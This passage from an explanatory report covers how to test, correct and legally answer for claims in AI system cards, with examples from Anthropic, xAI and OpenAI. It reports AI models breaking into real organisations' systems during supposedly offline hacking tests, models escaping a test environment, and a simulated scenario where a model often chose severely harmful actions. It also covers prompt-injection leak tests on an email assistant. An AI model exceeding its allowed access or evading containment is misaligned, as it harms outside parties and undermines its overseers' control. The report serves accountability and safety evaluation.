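In the example, that is (0.2 × 1 / 4) × 0.82, or about four percentage points. A related proof shows that testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers can also miss a well-hidden trigger if they send far fewer than 1/ε prompts. These worst-case results do not show that any particular model has such a trigger, but they do show why a tester should collect prompts from the people who will use the system, including unusual users, before adding more prompts of the same kind.

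A clean result also needs a date, because the provider may silently update the model afterwards.

### One sentence from a current card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The executive summary claims that Opus 5.5 was "slightly more even-handed on political prompts".

This is a marginal claim about observable behaviour, so outsiders can test it as long as both models remain available. The summary does not give the size of the difference. The same sentence describes a small fall in the election results as within the margin of error, but does not specify whether the gain in even-handedness was too.

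The next step is to find the evidence behind the claim. According to the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic's standard test of political even-handedness is open source and has 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the answers to each pair are comparable in depth and quality. The test uses Anthropic's public system prompt and combines results from runs with and without extended thinking. A tester should check the body of the Opus 5.5 card to confirm that Anthropic used the same version of the test.

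The evidence supports the claim only if at least three assumptions hold: the 150 topics resemble what people ask about, a Claude model can grade other Claude models fairly, and Opus 5.5 did not do better merely because it had seen the public prompts in training. Checking the first and third would require new prompts, while human graders can check the second.

To test the claim, the tester should run all 1,350 pairs on both Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 with the same grader and settings, and decide in advance how large a difference would count. Getting Opus 5.5 to write a one-sided speech would not test the claim, because Opus 5 might do the same. Comparing the score with one from an older card is also unsafe, because Anthropic warns that earlier models' results shift when it updates its tests.

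Suppose the grader finds Opus 5 even-handed on 1,270 pairs and Opus 5.5 on 1,290. The models got different verdicts on 80 pairs, of which 50 favoured Opus 5.5 and 30 favoured Opus 5. If the two were equally even-handed, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, so the claim looks well supported.

People then read the answers to those 80 pairs without knowing which model wrote which. They reject 15 of the verdicts that favoured Opus 5.5 and five of those that favoured Opus 5, because the answers were equally balanced. That leaves 35 verdicts for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Opus 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. They also read 100 of the other pairs and find no errors.

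The tester should report the quality of the documentation separately from confidence in the evidence, as *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) recommends. In this example entry, which uses invented results, the summary's wording is vague but the test behind it is public: "Claim: Opus 5.5 is slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts. Result: neither confirmed nor contradicted. On 5 December 2026 we ran Anthropic's 1,350 public prompt pairs on both models, with its public system prompt. After human review, 35 pairs favoured Opus 5.5 and 25 favoured Opus 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The summary does not give the size of the difference it claims. We did not test new topics or long conversations."

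## Correcting claims that fail, and answering for them

Outsiders can show that a published claim is wrong, but only the developer can change the document that customers rely on. If the developer corrects a number without noting the change, customers who approved the product because of the old number never learn that they should reconsider.

### What a correction should contain

Suppose the company with the email assistant finds a mistake in its card. The card reports that the assistant leaked a planted code word in 18 of 1,200 attacks with the outgoing-mail filter on. In July an engineer notices that the testers had loaded a stricter filter that no customer has. The company could put this entry at the top of the card:

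| Part of the correction | Example |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | The card said the test used the product's mail filter. It used a stricter one. |
| Claims affected | The 1.5% leak rate. The judgement on the drafts-only version stands, because that version cannot send mail. |
| Since when | In the card since 20 May; found on 9 July; corrected on 14 July |
| Tests rerun | Same snapshot and attacks, with the product's filter: 41 leaks in 1,200 (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.6%) |
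| Advice to customers | Turn on human approval for outgoing mail |

The law firm that receives 200 such attacks a month should now expect about seven leaks a month instead of about three. If the company had retired the snapshot and could not rerun the test, it would need to withdraw the 1.5% figure and say why.

*Blueprints of Trust* proposes a format for such records, called the Hazard-Aware System Card. The card is updated over time, with numbered versions and a log of known hazards. Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142 (ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard), modelled on the CVE numbers that security researchers use for software flaws. A developer, a customer and an auditor can use the identifier to be sure they are discussing the same problem.

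In the paper's worked example, users get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard a number, strengthens a guardrail, adds an instruction to the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card. In the changelog, the developer names the hazard, summarises the fix and lists the parts of the card that changed, but leaves out when the problem began, which earlier claims it undermines and how often the chatbot fails after the fix. The incident report appears only as an internal link.

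No central body issues these identifiers, so the paper suggests that developers assign their own for now, though it acknowledges that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. The card would also be machine-readable, so a customer's software could block a new version that lists a hazard with no mitigation status. Automation makes a card easier to update, but a person usually still has to notice when a sentence in it is false.

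### How xAI corrected its refusal results

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, describes a test of thousands of harmful requests in six languages. It reports that the model answered 0.00 of them, to two decimal places. On 17 November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the results in earlier cards covered only the English prompts, because of an error in the test settings. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its thinking mode and 5% in its other mode.

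The earlier card's description of the test had therefore been wrong for about three months. Because the test set is private, outsiders would have struggled to find the error, and xAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But the disclosure appears in the methods section of another model's card, where a Grok 4 customer might never look. The disclosure also gives no corrected figure for Grok 4 and no results by language.

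xAI warns that the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones, so readers can't tell how much of the rise from 0% to 7% comes from the added languages and how much from the new model. Suppose each language supplied a sixth of the prompts and Grok 4.1 refused every English one. It would then have answered 8.4% of the requests in the other five languages. A company deploying it in Mexico or Egypt would want to know that.

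More recent corrections are quicker and easier to find, but not always more informative. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) opens with a changelog dated five days after the card's release. In its last line, xAI reports correcting the results of four tests, including ones on hacking, self-harm and honesty. The changelog doesn't give the old values or the reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the corrections made the model look safer or more dangerous.

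Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a more useful entry. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. The clarification changed no numbers, but it lets readers see how much narrower the claim became.

### The offline test that was online

A scope statement can be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised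 access to the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Its reports give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic does not notice |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment |
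| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own records and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its first report |
| August | It finds the January incident while gathering records for METR |
| September | It publishes the fourth incident and a revised explanation |

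Anthropic took a day to find three incidents once it started looking, and a week to publish them. But a rival's disclosure prompted the search, and by then the stated condition had been false in at least one test since January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but left out some other runs that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for review by a Claude model, which found no further incidents of similar severity. A correction should describe the search behind it, because readers can learn little from a report of three incidents unless they know where the company looked.

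Anyone filling in the environment field of a scope statement for these tests would have written "offline". That entry would have been specific and sincere but wrong, because it described the intended set-up rather than the actual one. Hickey's supposedly offline coding agents had the same problem.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks evaluators to verify a test's isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to give models instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction cannot turn out to be false, but readers of a card need a statement of fact, so the environment field should say how the testers checked that statement. It could read, "Offline. We confirmed before each run that the test machine could not reach any outside address, and kept the logs."

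Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it said it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour had hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

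A reassuring detail from July also looked weaker by September. One research model had stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. This is a reason to doubt other parts of its earlier safety documents, not just the word "offline". In its September report, Anthropic announced an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

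Anthropic says it published quickly in July rather than wait for a full analysis. This was reasonable because the affected organisations and other developers needed the facts. A first report can give the facts and label any explanation as provisional, since working out why a model did something usually takes much longer than establishing that it did.

### False statements under SB 53

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

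A developer has to satisfy both parts of that exception. If a company reports that its weapons tests ran offline and believes it, the statement is in good faith, but a court might still find it unreasonable if nobody had checked the connection.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows the same limit in the codified law. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The law does not define how to count violations, so a false sentence repeated in five system cards might count as one violation or five.

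The rule also has gaps. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing this fine. False claims about bias, privacy or ordinary refusals usually fall outside the rule because they don't concern catastrophic risk. The law also contains no express duty to correct a published statement that later proves wrong, though a cautious developer would correct it promptly. The good-faith exception depends on how the developer made the statement, so it is unclear what happens if the developer learns of an error and leaves the statement online.

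An early public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. The framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the company was complying with the law, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general would have to prove a violation in court to collect a penalty.

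### Federal and state consumer law

Consumer law covers more kinds of claim than SB 53 does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to deceive, so even an honest error in a system card's refusal rate could be deceptive if customers relied on the figure.

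CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. The agency reportedly issued subpoenas in October. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. This one also covers more than the accuracy of safety documents, so it may end without settling whether any particular claim was deceptive.

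States have their own consumer-protection laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a letter in which a group of attorneys general assert that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They sent it after a security breach involving the company's AI. Eight state attorneys general reportedly sued OpenAI in October 2026. A complaint contains what a state hopes to prove, so anyone citing one in a review of a system card should call its contents allegations unless a court has ruled on them or OpenAI has admitted them.

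### Liability, vagueness and silence

Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason to prefer vague promises. OpenAI had an answer to the Midas Project because its framework was ambiguously worded. If the framework had named the safeguards and exactly which models needed them, the two sides could have argued only about whether the safeguards were in place.

Saying nothing can be even safer for a developer. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. *Blueprints of Trust* acknowledges a similar problem with hazard logs, which readers may treat as evidence of negligence. But a company with a long list of corrections may be checking its work more carefully than its competitors.

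SB 53's penalty alone is probably too small to discourage many precise claims. If a claim has a 5% chance of proving materially false, and the company would certainly pay the $1 million maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is $50,000. A large developer is unlikely to delete a useful claim to avoid that. Legal costs, bad publicity and suits under other laws are likely to worry it more. The small penalty also does little to discourage false claims.

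Lawmakers can discourage developers from leaving information out by specifying what a document must contain. SB 53 already penalises large developers that fail to publish the required documents. In its preamble, lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets developers decide how much detail to give. A stronger rule could require a scope statement for each safety test, an account of how testers confirmed the stated conditions, and a dated list of corrections. Developers could answer "not checked" but could not leave the field blank. Staff may still fill in such forms mechanically, and "offline" is an easy answer to give without checking.

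A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, would instead make it less risky for developers to admit errors. SB 53's good-faith exception is somewhat similar, but it protects developers whether or not they correct their mistakes. A narrower version could cover only developers that publish a correction within, say, 30 days of discovering an error, list the affected claims, and either rerun the test or withdraw the result. xAI's 2025 correction would not have qualified, because it neither gave new figures for the earlier models nor withdrew the old figures.

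A company could make a bold claim, benefit from it for months and correct it only when someone was about to expose it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by excluding claims that had no reasonable basis when the company made them.

SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so it is too early to measure its effect on what companies write. Two examples from other fields suggest that legal protection and openness can work together. In 1995 the US Congress gave companies a safe harbour for financial forecasts that carry suitable warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology firms issued more forecasts in the year after the law passed. Forecasts differ from test results, though, and an increase in their number doesn't necessarily mean their quality improved.

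The second example is the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not have caused the drop. But admitting mistakes did not lead to the large increase in claims that a cautious lawyer might have predicted.

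### Protecting staff who report errors

These rules work only if someone outside the company learns of the error. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

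The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An analyst who noticed that a refusal test used only English prompts might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The section also doesn't list journalists or independent researchers among the people staff may report to.

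According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protection. In Anthropic's case, the misconfigured machines were in an outside partner's test environment. Staff at such a partner may be the first to see that a condition in a system card is false, but this section would probably not protect them if they reported it.

From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employee reports. The summary may give the first evidence of how often employees use the law, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it will not show customers which company's claim an employee disputed.
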